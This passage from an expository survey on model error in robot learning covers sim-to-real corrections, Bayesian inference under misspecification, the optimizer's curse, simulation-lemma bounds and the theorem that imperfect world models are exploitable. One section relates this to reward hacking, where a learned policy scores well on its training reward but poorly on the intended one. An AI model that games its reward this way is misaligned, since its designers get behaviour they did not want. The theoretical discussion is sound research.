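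The correction also applies only to the robot that supplied the data. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) cites as a drawback that refitting ASAP on other hardware requires new recordings. *TAM* (2026) adds that a new policy or task may need new data or a retrained correction.

### Events that the past does not reveal

Yao, Chang and Chen (2026), in *World Translation*, make the more basic criticism that residual methods calculate the correction from what the robot has observed so far, and those observations sometimes lack the necessary information. Suppose a robot without cameras walks over scattered blocks. Half the time its foot lands on a block 5 cm high, and half the time on the floor. Its joint sensors give the same readings beforehand in both cases, so a model trained to minimise squared error predicts a height of 2.5 cm, which never occurs. An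 ensemble would represent the two outcomes as noise.

A simulator does have this information, because its state includes the position of every block. World Translation uses it in three steps:

1. Run the simulator for one step, and let a network compress what happened into a short code.
2. Translate that code into the one that the same event would have produced on the real robot.
3. Decode the result into a corrected next state, and overwrite the simulator's state with it.

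Nobody can reproduce exactly the same footfall in simulation and reality, so the translator trains on unmatched recordings from both. One training rule is that translating a code to the other domain and back should return the original. The method makes the outcomes of simulated contacts more like real ones, and a policy can then train on them, but it can't predict what a real foot will hit next.

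The team tested one-step predictions between two simulators with different physical parameters. For a Go2 quadruped carrying a box with a loose 5 kg ball inside, World Translation had a mean squared error of 0.148, compared with 0.298 for a network that relied on past observations. Over longer rollouts, World Translation was the most accurate method up to about 30 steps. After that, its errors accumulated, partly because overwriting the visible state leaves the simulator's internal variables unchanged.

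On a real Go2 with the ball, the team collected 20 minutes of data and fine-tuned the policy. The fine-tuned policy's error in turning speed was 0.18 rad/s, compared with 0.25 without adaptation and 0.33 with domain randomisation. They did not test a residual method on the real robot, and none of their experiments included a delta-action model, so they have not shown that World Translation beats ASAP. World Translation also can't add an effect that the simulator lacks altogether. If the simulated robot carried no ball, there would be no ball effect to translate, whereas a residual could still learn the ball's average effect.

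### Data, scale and unfamiliar situations

The tasks behind these results differ too much for a strict ranking, but the approaches have clearly different strengths:

| | Gaussian process | Probabilistic ensemble | Simulator with a learned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data used | 17.5 s for the cart-pole | 11 minutes for the Mini Wheelbot | 100 motions for four ankle joints (ASAP), 20 minutes (World Translation) |
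| Scale | Small datasets and smooth motion | Large datasets and abrupt contact | Whole humanoids, if the simulator already covers most of the physics |
| Far from the data | Returns to its starting assumption, with a wide variance | Networks usually disagree, but nothing guarantees it | The simulator's physics plus a correction that may be wrong |

Neither ASAP nor World Translation estimates where its correction is unreliable. But a residual can be a Gaussian process. Lanier and colleagues cite a drone-racing system that used such residuals in its simulator and reached the level of expert human pilots. In the puck example, suppose the robot keeps its simulator with μ = 0.30 and uses a Gaussian process only for the simulator's error, which an engineer expects to be about 20 cm. After the same single practice slide at 1.0 m/s, the prediction for 2.2 m/s is 0.82 ± 0.20 m, instead of 0.01 ±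 1.00 m without the simulator. The true distance is 0.99 m.

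## When no setting of the model is right

Bayes' rule gave the puck robot a good estimate of friction because one value of μ was right. Now suppose μ is 0.30 when the puck moves slower than 1 m/s and 0.20 when it moves faster. The robot's model still uses one μ for all speeds, so every setting of the model is wrong.

The robot practises with 100 slow pushes, all released below 1 m/s. Each gives a reading of μ near 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.03 as before. The prior has a precision of 400 and the readings add 100 × 1,111, so the posterior is 0.30 ± 0.003. To reach 1.0 m, the robot picks a speed of 2.43 m/s. According to its model, the puck will pass the table's edge, at 1.15 m, only if μ is below 0.261. That is 13 standard deviations below the estimate, so the calculated risk from friction is less than one in 10³⁸.

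The real slide has a fast part and a slow part:

- From 2.43 to 1 m/s, with μ = 0.20, the puck travels (2.43² − 1²)/(2 × 0.20 × 9.81) = 1.25 m.
- From 1 m/s to rest, with μ = 0.30, it travels 1²/(2 × 0.30 × 9.81) = 0.17 m.

The total is 1.42 m, so the puck falls. Before practice, the robot estimated the risk of this at 22%. The slow pushes lowered that estimate to almost zero but did not change the shot.

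### Why the posterior narrows around a wrong value

Statisticians measure how badly a model fits a process with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

D(P ‖ P_θ) = E_P[ log( p(x) / p_θ(x) ) ]

Here p(x) is the probability of the data x under the real process and p_θ(x) is their probability under the model with setting θ. The average is over data from the real process. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The setting that minimises it is the *pseudo-true parameter*, and with enough data the posterior normally concentrates around it.

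Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a short argument for why. Take two settings with divergences K₁ and K₂. After n observations, Bayes' rule has multiplied the odds of the first against the second by about

exp( n (K₂ − K₁) ).

This formula depends only on the difference between the divergences, so when both settings fit badly, the odds in favour of the slightly better one still grow exponentially.

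For bell curves of equal width, the divergence is the squared difference between their means, divided by 2σ². The pseudo-true μ is therefore the average reading. Suppose half the practice pushes are slow and half are at 2.43 m/s. A fast push gives a reading of v²/(2gd) = 0.212, so the average is 0.256, which predicts neither kind of push correctly. But its divergence is 1.08 per push lower than that of 0.30, so after ten pushes the odds favour it over 0.30 by about 50,000 to 1.

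| Practice | Estimate of μ | Where a shot meant for 1.0 m would stop |
|---|---|---|
| 100 slow pushes | 0.300 ± 0.003 | 1.42 m |
| 50 slow and 50 fast | 0.256 ± 0.003 | 1.20 m |
| 100 fast pushes | 0.212 ± 0.003 | 0.98 m |

The estimate depends on how the robot practised as well as on the table, and the stated uncertainty is the same in every row. The cube tosses described earlier seem to be a real example, since each simulator's best-fitting friction differed from the value measured in a tilt test.

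An ensemble may not reveal the problem, because its models can differ only in ways that their shared assumptions allow. Suppose we train five copies of the one-coefficient model, each on a different resample of the 100 slow pushes. Their predictions for the fast shot differ by about 1 cm, but all are wrong by about 42 cm. The predictions of more flexible networks would probably differ more for fast pushes, because no formula ties those predictions to the slow ones. But if every network lacks the same input, such as the temperature of the table, more data will bring them all to the same wrong average.

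### Different answers from the same data

Under structural error, the result can also depend on the inference method. Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, review this problem and illustrate it with a moving-average model,

y_t = w_t + θ w_{t−1}.

Each w is random noise with variance 1, and θ, between −1 and 1, sets how much of the noise carries over to the next step. The data come from a different process, which has no carry-over and whose spread rises and falls over time. The inference methods receive the variance of 100 values and the covariance between neighbouring values. Under the model, the variance is 1 + θ² and the covariance is θ, while the real process gives about 0.0007 and 0. No θ can bring the model's variance below 1, but θ = 0 matches the covariance and comes closest overall, so it is the answer a modeller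 would want.

Four standard methods gave these results:

- Approximate Bayesian computation, the accept-or-reject method described earlier, settled on 0.
- Synthetic likelihood, which treats the summaries as a bell curve with a mean and spread estimated from simulations, gave several peaks away from 0.
- A network that outputs the posterior directly, as in BayesSim, did well.
- A network that learns the likelihood put its posterior at the edge of the allowed range.

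Synthetic likelihood goes wrong because it measures the mismatch relative to the scatter of the simulated summaries. At θ = 1 the model's variance is 2, which is further from the truth than at θ = 0, but the summaries also scatter more. The mismatch is about 7.1 standard deviations at θ = 0 and 6.3 at θ = 1 by standard large-sample formulas, so the worse setting gets the higher likelihood. Kelly and colleagues say it is hard to predict how the two network methods will behave in such cases. The good result from the network that outputs the posterior directly is therefore weak evidence that it would succeed on a robot.

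### Checking for a misfit

The most common test is a *posterior predictive check*, which simulates data with settings drawn from the posterior and checks whether they resemble the real data. After 50 slow and 50 fast pushes, the puck model predicts an average reading of 0.256 for the fast ones, give or take 0.004. The real average is 0.212, so the model clearly fails the check.

Kelly and colleagues describe several other diagnostics. One is to train a classifier to distinguish simulated from real data, where high accuracy suggests that the simulator is wrong. Another is to compare the estimates from different versions of approximate Bayesian computation, which should roughly agree if the model is right. The usual test of a neural network, its error on held-out examples, can't show whether the simulator is wrong, because those examples come from the same simulator as the training data.

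After 100 slow pushes, however, the puck model passes all these checks because it predicts slow pushes perfectly. The checks can find a misfit only in data already collected, so a single fast push would be more informative than any further analysis of the slow ones.

### Three remedies and their costs

The first remedy that Kelly and colleagues discuss is to fit *robust summaries*, which are features of the data that the model can reproduce and that small disturbances hardly change. Suppose one of 100 slow pushes hits a crumb and stops after a tenth of the usual distance. Its reading of 3.0 raises the average from 0.300 to 0.327, a rise of nine posterior standard deviations, but barely changes the median. In the moving-average example, leaving out the variance removes the conflict. This remedy loses information, and someone has to decide which features matter. Discarding the slow pushes is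 sensible for a robot that will make fast shots but would be a mistake for one that will push slowly.

*Generalised Bayesian inference* replaces the log-likelihood with another measure of misfit L and gives it a weight w:

posterior ∝ prior × exp( −w Σ L(yᵢ, θ) )

The ordinary posterior has w = 1 and L equal to the negative log-likelihood. A smaller w makes the data count for less. With w = 0.01, the 100 slow pushes count as one, and the puck robot's estimate widens to 0.30 ± 0.026. The calculated risk of falling rises to 6%, but the center of the estimate doesn't move, and the puck still falls. Kelly and colleagues report that this kind of down-weighting was ineffective or even harmful in tests with likelihoods estimated from simulations, because it changes the width of the posterior but can't move its peak.

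Changing L can move the peak. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is very sensitive to outliers, and other measures of distance are less so. The review cites a comparison on contaminated data in which one of these, the maximum mean discrepancy, did best. But the choice of distance also determines the pseudo-true parameter, the best choice varies by problem, and some distances are slow to compute on large datasets.

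The third remedy adds an *explicit error term* for each summary:

real summary = simulated summary + γ

A prior keeps each γ near zero unless fitting the data requires a large value. In the moving-average example, the γ for the variance moved far from its prior, which showed that the model could not reproduce the variance. The posterior for θ also came closer to 0. Kelly and colleagues consider the extra computation small.

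When the data fit more than one explanation, the choice between them still depends on the prior on γ. In the mixed puck data, the robot could keep μ = 0.30 and shift the fast readings by −0.088, or keep μ = 0.212 and shift the slow ones by +0.088. The usual prior gives both explanations the same probability. With the error term, the robot could detect the conflict but still wouldn't know which value of μ to use for the next shot.

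### Recent results on overconfidence

O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, used a network to learn the size of the error term from real data. They trained it on 100,000 simulations and 10,000 observations, without giving it the observations' true parameters. In these tests, a deliberately altered simulator stood in for the real world. The table shows how well each method's stated confidence matched how often it was right. A score of 0 is ideal, a negative score means overconfidence, and −0.5 would mean that the stated ranges never contained the truth.

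| Task | What the simulator got wrong | Standard network | Fixed error term | Learned error term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour growth | Dead cells missing from the tumour's core | −0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Epidemic | Late reporting at weekends | −0.45 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Pendulum | Measurement noise of 20%, not 5% | −0.45 | −0.21 | 0.19 |
| Star spectra | An unusual population of stars | −0.29 | −0.49 | 0.01 |

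The fixed error term worked when its assumed form suited the real discrepancy, but it failed badly on the stars. The learned error term never gave overconfident estimates, though its estimates for the pendulum were too cautious. The standard network's estimates for the pendulum were a little more accurate (an error of 0.06 compared with 0.09), but its uncertainty ranges were far too narrow.

The learned error term needs several stages of training. It performed poorly with very few real observations and was stable with more than about 100, which is a lot if each one requires a separate robot run. Bias can remain if the true discrepancy doesn't fit the assumed family of errors. Yu and Liu's related corrections for the four-wheeled robot, described earlier, did help on real hardware.

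Delaunoy (2024), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, shows that the network's approximation of the posterior can be too narrow even when the simulator is right. He reduces this overconfidence with a training penalty that favours cautious answers, or with Bayesian neural networks, which represent uncertainty about their own weights. A wider posterior helps with approximation errors, but it would still be centred on 0.30 after the slow pushes.

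The usual way to construct a confidence interval is to test each setting and keep those that the data do not reject. Its guarantee concerns the true setting, so it does not apply when no setting is right. In *Robust Simulation Based Inference*, Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman (2025) instead construct intervals for the setting closest to the truth under a chosen distance. For the puck, this would give a valid interval for the best single μ, but the interval would not account for the error in the fast shot.

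No general solution has appeared since. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) describes how a network could confidently underestimate the peak storm surge of a rare Category 5 hurricane, and nobody would notice without running diagnostics. *Scalable Diffusion SBI for Compositional Inference under Simulator Misspecification* (2026) notes a lack of methods for turning better predictions into better parameter estimates.

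### Data that never expose the error

A robot usually chooses its own actions, so its model influences which data it collects. Suppose the table is longer, the target is at 1.3 m and the robot can release the puck at no more than 2.5 m/s. With μ = 0.30, the model predicts that a single shot would need 2.77 m/s to reach the target, so the robot rules it out. Instead, it pushes the puck slowly towards the target and releases it at low speed right beside it. Every release gives another estimate of μ near 0.30. A shot at 2.33 m/s would actually have reached the target, but the robot never tries one that fast, so it doesn't find this out.

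Esponda and Pouzo study such situations in economics. In a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, each agent's actions are best given its beliefs, and its beliefs are the closest fit, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the data those actions produce. They prove that if agents learn by Bayes' rule and their behaviour settles down, it settles into such an equilibrium. The data don't cover actions the agent never tries, so its beliefs about those can stay wrong indefinitely.

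Trying every action does not always correct a wrong model. In one of their examples, an instructor praises good performances and criticises bad ones. Each performance is independent of the last, so a student will usually do better after a bad performance and worse after a good one, whatever the instructor says. An instructor whose model leaves this out concludes that criticism helps and praise harms. The instructor keeps using both, but each new student seems to confirm the mistake.

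Behaviour may also fail to settle on one action. In another example, a seller can charge 2, which gives average sales of 34, or 10, which gives average sales of 2. The low price earns more revenue, 68 compared with 20. But the seller's model allows only demand lines that are too flat to fit both points. After a long run at the low price, the model fits sales there exactly and predicts sales of 10 at the high price, for revenue of 100. The seller therefore raises the price, sales collapse, and the new data make the low price look better again. In the only equilibrium, the seller mixes the two prices and charges the high one 1 time in 36.

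Some structural errors do no harm. Esponda and Pouzo describe a taxpayer who wrongly thinks that the marginal tax rate is the same at every income. If her model is a straight line with a free intercept, she learns the correct marginal rate at her own income and works the right amount. The puck example has a similar equilibrium. If the robot practises only the shot it intends to make and updates μ after each attempt, it can settle on μ = 0.217 and a speed of 2.06 m/s, which stops the puck at exactly 1.0 m even though the model is wrong about every other speed.

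### Collecting data where the policy goes

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a method that doesn't assume that any model in the class is right. They start with the usual procedure, which collects data once, fits a model and plans in it. For a learned policy π̂ and any other policy π′, they prove that

cost(π̂) ≤ cost(π′) + planning error + ½ (c_π̂ + c_π′) H ε.

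Here ε is the model's average prediction error on the training data, and H grows with the planning horizon. The factor c_π is the largest ratio of how often policy π visits a situation to how often that situation appears in the training data. The puck model's ε is almost zero on the slow pushes it was trained on. But the chosen shot never occurs in that data, so c_π̂ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

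Their method removes c_π̂ from the bound by repeating four steps:

1. Plan a policy in the current model.
2. Collect half of the new data by running that policy, and half from a fixed source of exploration, such as an expert's runs.
3. Add the new data to all the earlier data.
4. Fit the model again.

If some model in the class fits the combined data well, the method finds a policy nearly as good as any that the exploration data cover. If no model does, the poor fit shows that the engineer needs a better class of model.

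In the puck example, if the exploration data are slow pushes, the estimate of μ settles near 0.257 and the puck still falls, at 1.20 m. But the combined data contain two groups of readings, around 0.30 and 0.21, and no single μ can fit both, which shows that the model is missing some structure. If the exploration data are shots at about 2 m/s, one μ fits all the relevant data and the puck lands close to the target. Ross and Bagnell therefore advise exploring the states that good policies visit.

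They tested the method on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables. In one task, the helicopter had to hover despite noise and a control delay that their linear models couldn't represent. The one-off procedure worked well with only one of three sources of exploration data, while the iterative method worked with all three. The iterative method eventually beat a controller derived from the true equations, linearised around the hovering position, because the noise and delay often pushed the helicopter away from that position. An earlier iterative method, which used expert data only in the first round, improved and then stalled. However, every round requires new planning and new runs on the machine, including runs of policies that may be bad.

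### Rohrs's example

An *adaptive controller* adjusts its own settings while the machine runs, so an error in its model can make the machine unstable before anyone can check the fit. For example, the system P₁ from the discussion of abstraction leaves out two 25-millisecond lags that P₂ includes. Under the feedback u = −ky, P₁ is stable for every positive gain k, but P₂ becomes unstable when k exceeds 0.84.

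Suppose an engineer who knows only P₁ wants to hold the output at zero and lets the controller raise the gain k at a rate proportional to the square of the measured output. The gain should stop rising once the output reaches zero. But if the sensor has a constant offset d, the measured output settles at d/(1 + 100k), which is never zero. The gain therefore keeps rising slowly and eventually passes 0.84. The real machine, P₂, then starts to oscillate, which makes the gain rise faster.

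This is a simplified version of a problem that Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, found in the leading adaptive algorithms of the time. Those algorithms change each gain at a rate proportional to the tracking error multiplied by a measured signal. If both contain a sine wave of the same frequency, the product generally has a non-zero average, and the gain keeps growing. Rohrs and colleagues identified two ways for this to happen:

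- The command itself contains a sine wave at a frequency where the neglected dynamics delay the response by half a cycle. Corrections then reinforce the error.
- A disturbance of any frequency, even a constant one, keeps the error from reaching zero. The gain drifts upwards until the neglected dynamics make the loop unstable.

The existing stability proofs did not cover these cases because they assumed that the engineer knew the machine's structure, including how many lags it has. In an earlier report with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) had concluded that engineers could not use such algorithms for practical adaptive control. The 1985 paper limits the claim to the published algorithms when implemented without changes.

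One reply was to vary the command enough for the controller to identify its parameters properly. This makes the ideal system stable enough to tolerate some model error. Rohrs and colleagues answered that the tolerable error may be extremely small. Their destabilising sine waves also count as sufficiently varied by the usual measure, so the command has to vary mainly at low frequencies, where the model is accurate. Jenkins, Annaswamy and colleagues later added, in *Convergence Properties of Adaptive Systems and the Definition of Exponential Stability*, that a varied command does not by itself guarantee rapid convergence from every starting point.

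In another reply, Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) agreed that small lags left out of the model can violate the condition the proofs relied on, and discussed a separate stability criterion for controllers that adapt slowly.

A third approach, *projection*, keeps the adapted settings within fixed bounds. Choosing the bounds still requires some knowledge of what the model leaves out. In the example above, capping k at 0.5 would prevent the instability, but capping it at 0.9 would not. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) describe most earlier replies as qualitative or valid only near the desired behaviour in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. They prove that projection keeps all signals bounded, whatever the command, for a class of neglected dynamics that includes Rohrs's own example. The proof covers machines whose modelled part has a single state.

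Similar limits apply to adaptive controllers that use neural networks. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability for a controller that treats its current estimates as correct, provided the unmodelled part of the dynamics stays below a threshold. A larger network may reduce the unmodelled part, but it can also lower the threshold, because its output may change more sharply with its input. It is still unknown how these two effects balance for a given network.

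## How planning enlarges model error

Fitting rarely removes all of a model's error, and planning can enlarge what is left in two ways. Errors accumulate over a long rollout, even when the robot evaluates only one plan, because each prediction starts from the previous one. A planner that compares many plans also tends to choose one whose errors make it look better than it is, even if each plan is a single action, such as a shot at the puck.

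### Accumulation over a rollout

Suppose a model's prediction is off by at most e after one step, and that each step multiplies the distance between two nearby states by at most L. After H steps, the error is at most

e (1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹).

Each term is the error from one step, multiplied by L once for every step since. For L above 1, the sum grows roughly as eLᴴ/(L − 1), the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introductory text, gives. An error of 1 mm per step can have very different results after 50 steps:

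| L | Largest error after 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 cm |
| 1.0 | 5 cm |
| 1.1 | 1.16 m |

L depends on the machine and on how the robot controls it. A pole balanced on a cart falls faster the further it leans, so under a fixed sequence of commands L is above 1. A controller that keeps the pole upright shrinks small differences, bringing L below 1.

Replanning from real observations and several other methods limit the accumulation of model error, but *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that none prevents it entirely.

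Prediction errors accumulate over the steps of a plan, so a low one-step error doesn't guarantee good long plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a learned model, with one-step errors spanning a sevenfold range, on a simulated two-room navigation task. The more accurate versions planned better for nearby goals, but the two most accurate did worse than random actions for distant ones. Choosing a version by its one-step error would have selected the worst of the three for distant goals, though this is only one task and three versions.

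### From wrong predictions to wrong returns

The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, turns errors in a model into a limit on the error in a policy's predicted return. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let h = 1/(1−γ) be the effective horizon, which is also the largest possible return. Let ρ be the model's largest error in predicted reward. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, over all states and actions. For any policy, the predicted and real returns then differ by at most

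ρh + δh(h − 1).

The horizon appears twice in the second term because a wrong transition can happen at any step and affect every later reward. Without discounting, a wrong transition at the first of H steps can affect H − 1 later rewards, one at the second step can affect H − 2, and so on, for a total of H(H − 1)/2. With δ = 0.01, the error limit is 0.45 for 10 steps and 49.5 for 100 steps, so a horizon ten times as long allows an error about a hundred times as large.

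For long horizons the lemma gives impossible numbers. With h = 100 and δ = 0.02 it allows an error of 198, although no return can exceed 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace this to the usual proof, which adds another δ of misplaced probability at every step, even when the total has passed 100%. They instead track how much probability the model and reality still share. After t steps this is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ, which shrinks towards zero but never below it. Summing over all steps gives the limit

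h − (1 − ρ)h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

This limit cannot be lowered, because a case has been constructed that reaches it. A walking robot might receive a reward of 1 for each step it stays upright and nothing after a fall. In its model it never falls, but in reality it has a 1% chance of falling at each step.

| Effective horizon | Predicted return | Real return | Error (equals the new limit) | Limit from the original lemma |
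|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 909 | 9,990 |

At short horizons the two limits nearly agree. At long ones the error levels off, because a robot can't fall twice.

Both limits compare the predicted and real returns of the same policy. An agent that uses its model to choose between policies can lose twice as much. If each predicted return may be off by up to B, it may be B too low for the best policy and B too high for a worse one, so the agent may choose a policy whose real return is up to 2B below the best.

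### Selection of favourable errors

Now suppose every plan is truly worth 0, and the model's estimate of each plan has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average. But the planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, and that one is usually too high:

| Number of plans | Average estimate for the chosen plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
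| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and described it for business decisions. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a two-line proof that doesn't assume normal distributions or equally good plans. The chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as the truly best plan's, and its true value is no higher, so the chosen plan is overestimated by at least as much as the truly best plan. The truly best plan's estimate is right on average, so the chosen plan's estimate is, on average, either right or too high.

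In this example the chosen plan returns less than predicted, but the planner loses nothing because all the plans are equally good. It does lose when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose a robot has ten familiar plans, each truly worth 1, which its model estimates with a typical error of 0.1. The best of them looks worth about 1.15. Now add ten unfamiliar plans that are truly worth 0, with a typical error of 1. The best of those looks worth 1.5 on average, and the planner picks an unfamiliar plan nearly three times in four. Its average real return falls from 1 to about 0.27. With a hundred unfamiliar plans, it almost always picks one of them and its average return drops to about 0, so searching more plans has made the robot perform worse.

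Learned models usually have their largest errors far from their training data, so a planner that picks the action with the best predicted outcome tends to pick unfamiliar ones. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in self-driving cars. Recordings of competent drivers rarely show a car braking late or pulling out early. If a model trained on them wrongly predicts that such a manoeuvre will end well, the planner will prefer that manoeuvre to what the drivers did.

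### Errors that don't change the choice

Only errors that differ between plans can affect which plan is chosen. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If that amount is 1 and the errors are independent, the chosen option is overestimated by 0.5 on average. If the errors are always the same for both, the average overestimate is zero. A model that is too optimistic about the robot's battery may add the same amount to every plan and leave the choice unchanged. Real differences between the plans also help, because a clearly better plan is chosen despite the errors.

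In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured how model errors affect the choice of plan in networks that plan from camera images. At each state they fixed a set of 128 candidate plans and ran every one in the simulator, which stood in for the real world, to compare the model's choice with the one perfect predictions would have produced. Between 35% and 83% of the variation in the original models' scoring errors came from error shared by all candidates at a given state, which could not affect the choice.

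Further training lowered the prediction error in all 18 combinations of model, task and training method, but in the development tests it significantly improved the choices in only 7. In two of the combinations the error fell by 23%, which closed half the gap to the choices made with perfect predictions when the task was pushing a block to a target, but none of the gap when the task was moving a cube.

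Searching more candidates did not help much either. Choices based on predictions levelled off as the number of candidates grew, even though choices based on true outcomes kept improving. In one closed-loop test on the pushing task, tripling the number of samples barely changed the success rate (89.3% compared with 89.6%), while averaging the scores of three separately trained models raised it to 92.0%. One would expect this pattern if each model's own errors determined the choice between nearly equal plans.

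Replanning can make up for many of these bad choices. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports that two published models often scored another plan higher than a successful one that the search had already found. Yet planning with the same models succeeded on every task when the agent could observe the result and plan again.

### Any difference in ranking includes a reversal

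If only the ranking of plans matters, one can ask whether a wrong model could still rank every policy correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that this almost never happens when the agent has many policies to choose from. It calls a model and reality *exploitable* if there are two policies A and B for which

J_real(A) > J_real(B) but J_model(B) > J_model(A).

In the puck robot's model, a shot at 2.43 m/s reaches the target and a shot at 2.22 m/s stops 16 cm short. On the real table, the faster shot falls off the edge and the slower one lands on target.

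The theorem covers any two nontrivial transition models that are not equivalent. A model is *trivial* if it gives every policy the same return, and two models are *equivalent* if they rank all policies identically, ties included. Such a pair is exploitable if the set of policies contains some policy together with every slight adjustment of that policy's action probabilities.

The proof treats those probabilities as dials. Each model's *gradient* is the direction of turning the dials that raises its return fastest. If the two models' gradients point in different directions at any setting, some small turn raises the return in one model and lowers it in the other, so the settings before and after it form a reversed pair. For example, one notch on either of two dials might add 1 to the return in the model, while in reality the first dial adds 1 and the second only 0.9. Turning the first up by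 0.95 notches and the second down by one then lowers the predicted return by 0.05 but raises the real return by 0.05.

The remaining possibility is that the gradients point the same way at every setting in the region. Because the return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, agreement in a small region implies agreement everywhere. The two models then rank all policies identically, a case the theorem excludes.

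Restricting the agent to good policies doesn't help. The theorem also holds for the set of policies whose return is within any fixed distance of the best, and for the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state.

The result is a little weaker than the paper's title suggests. The theorem assumes that the two models are not equivalent, which already means that their rankings differ somewhere. It adds only that the differences can't all be ties, where one model ranks two policies equally and the other doesn't. A wrong model can still rank every policy correctly, for instance if its only errors concern things that never affect the reward. But if its errors do affect the reward, the gradients would match at every setting only by coincidence.

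### Relation to reward hacking

The definition copies an earlier one of *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns a high return under the reward used in training and a low one under the reward the designers intended. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that reward hacking is unavoidable on rich policy sets in the same sense. Their proof relies on the return being proportional to the rewards. The new theorem needed the gradient argument, which covers both cases, because the return isn't proportional to the transition probabilities.

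When a wrong transition model misranks two policies, a wrong reward can always produce the same misranking with correct dynamics. If policy A is really better but the model prefers policy B, this reward can be defined for each state and action as how often B visits that state and takes that action in reality, minus how often A does. Under the correct dynamics, B earns more of this reward than A.

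A wrong transition model, however, can't always reproduce the effect of a wrong reward. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for pressing its left-hand button, whatever happens afterwards. If its model wrongly gives that reward for the right-hand button instead, it will rank pressing right above pressing left. An error in the transition model alone can't reverse the ranking, because what happens after the press doesn't affect the reward.

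An observer who knows only that an agent prefers B to A therefore can't tell whether its model or its goal is wrong. Comparing the agent's predictions with outcomes can show which is wrong, as with the two puck robots at the start.

For a fixed, finite list of policies, there is always a non-equivalent substitute reward that doesn't reverse the ranking of any pair on the list, except in degenerate cases. The paper shows that no such guarantee exists for transition models. Its counterexample is harmless, though, because every transition model ranks its three policies correctly. One policy always earns the reward in both states, another never does, and the third does so in only one state. It is not known in general which finite lists are safe.

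### The safe horizon

A reversal of 0.05 may not matter, so the paper also defines a version with a tolerance ε. The model and reality are *ε-exploitable* if, for some pair of policies A and B, A beats B by more than ε in reality but B beats A by more than ε in the model.

Such a disagreement needs large errors. If the two gaps add up to more than 2ε, the model must misjudge at least one of the two policies by more than ε. Lobel and Parr's limit gives the largest possible misjudgement, so the longest horizon at which it stays within ε is

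H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2.

For δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the square root is √400 = 20, so H = (2 + 20)/2 = 11. Substituting H = 11 into the limit gives 11 − 11/(1 + 10 × 0.01) = 1, which equals ε. An effective horizon of 11 steps means γ = 0.909. A robot that acts ten times a second can plan about 1.1 seconds ahead.

A simpler rule, √(ε/δ), is always on the safe side and gives 10 here. It shows that a horizon ten times as long needs a model about a hundred times as accurate. That depends on keeping the tolerance fixed while the possible return grows. If the tolerance is instead 10% of the largest possible return, the same limit gives a horizon that grows in proportion to 1/δ:

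| Model error δ | Safe horizon for ε = 1 | Safe horizon for ε = 10% of the largest return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 112 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |

"Safe" has a narrow meaning here. Suppose a robot can walk in two ways over the horizon of 11. The first never leads to a fall in reality, but the model predicts a 1% risk at each step, so its return is 11 in reality and 10 in the model. The second has a 2% risk per step in reality and just under 1% in the model, so its return is 9.2 in reality and slightly above 10 in the model. The robot chooses the second way and loses 1.8, which is more than the tolerance of 1. The pair still doesn't count as 1-exploitable, because the two returns in the model are so close.

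### How large the reversals are

The theorem shows only that a reversed pair exists. The reversal may be small, and an optimiser may not find it, though experiments with learned models show that optimisers sometimes find such reversals.

The paper's own examples show that δ is a poor guide to the damage in any particular case, even though nobody can improve the formula without knowing more about the task. The examples use three states, γ = 0.9 and policies that choose between two actions with probabilities that don't depend on the state. One wrong model mixes the true transitions with 30% pure chance. Its δ is 0.14, and the formula would allow reversals of up to 5.58, but it ranks all these policies correctly. Two other models, found by computer search, have reversals of 0.66 and 4.35, where the formula allows 8.79 and 8.52. The model with the smaller reversal has the larger δ.

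One reason is that δ depends only on the worst state and action. If a robot's model is completely wrong about one door in a large building, δ is 1 and the safe horizon for ε = 1 falls to 2 steps, however accurate the rest of the model is. This is much too cautious for a robot that never goes near the door. But if the model wrongly shows a shortcut behind the door, the planner will send the robot there, so the average error over past data could be too optimistic. The bound by Ross and Bagnell in the previous section deals with this by comparing where a policy goes with where the data came from.

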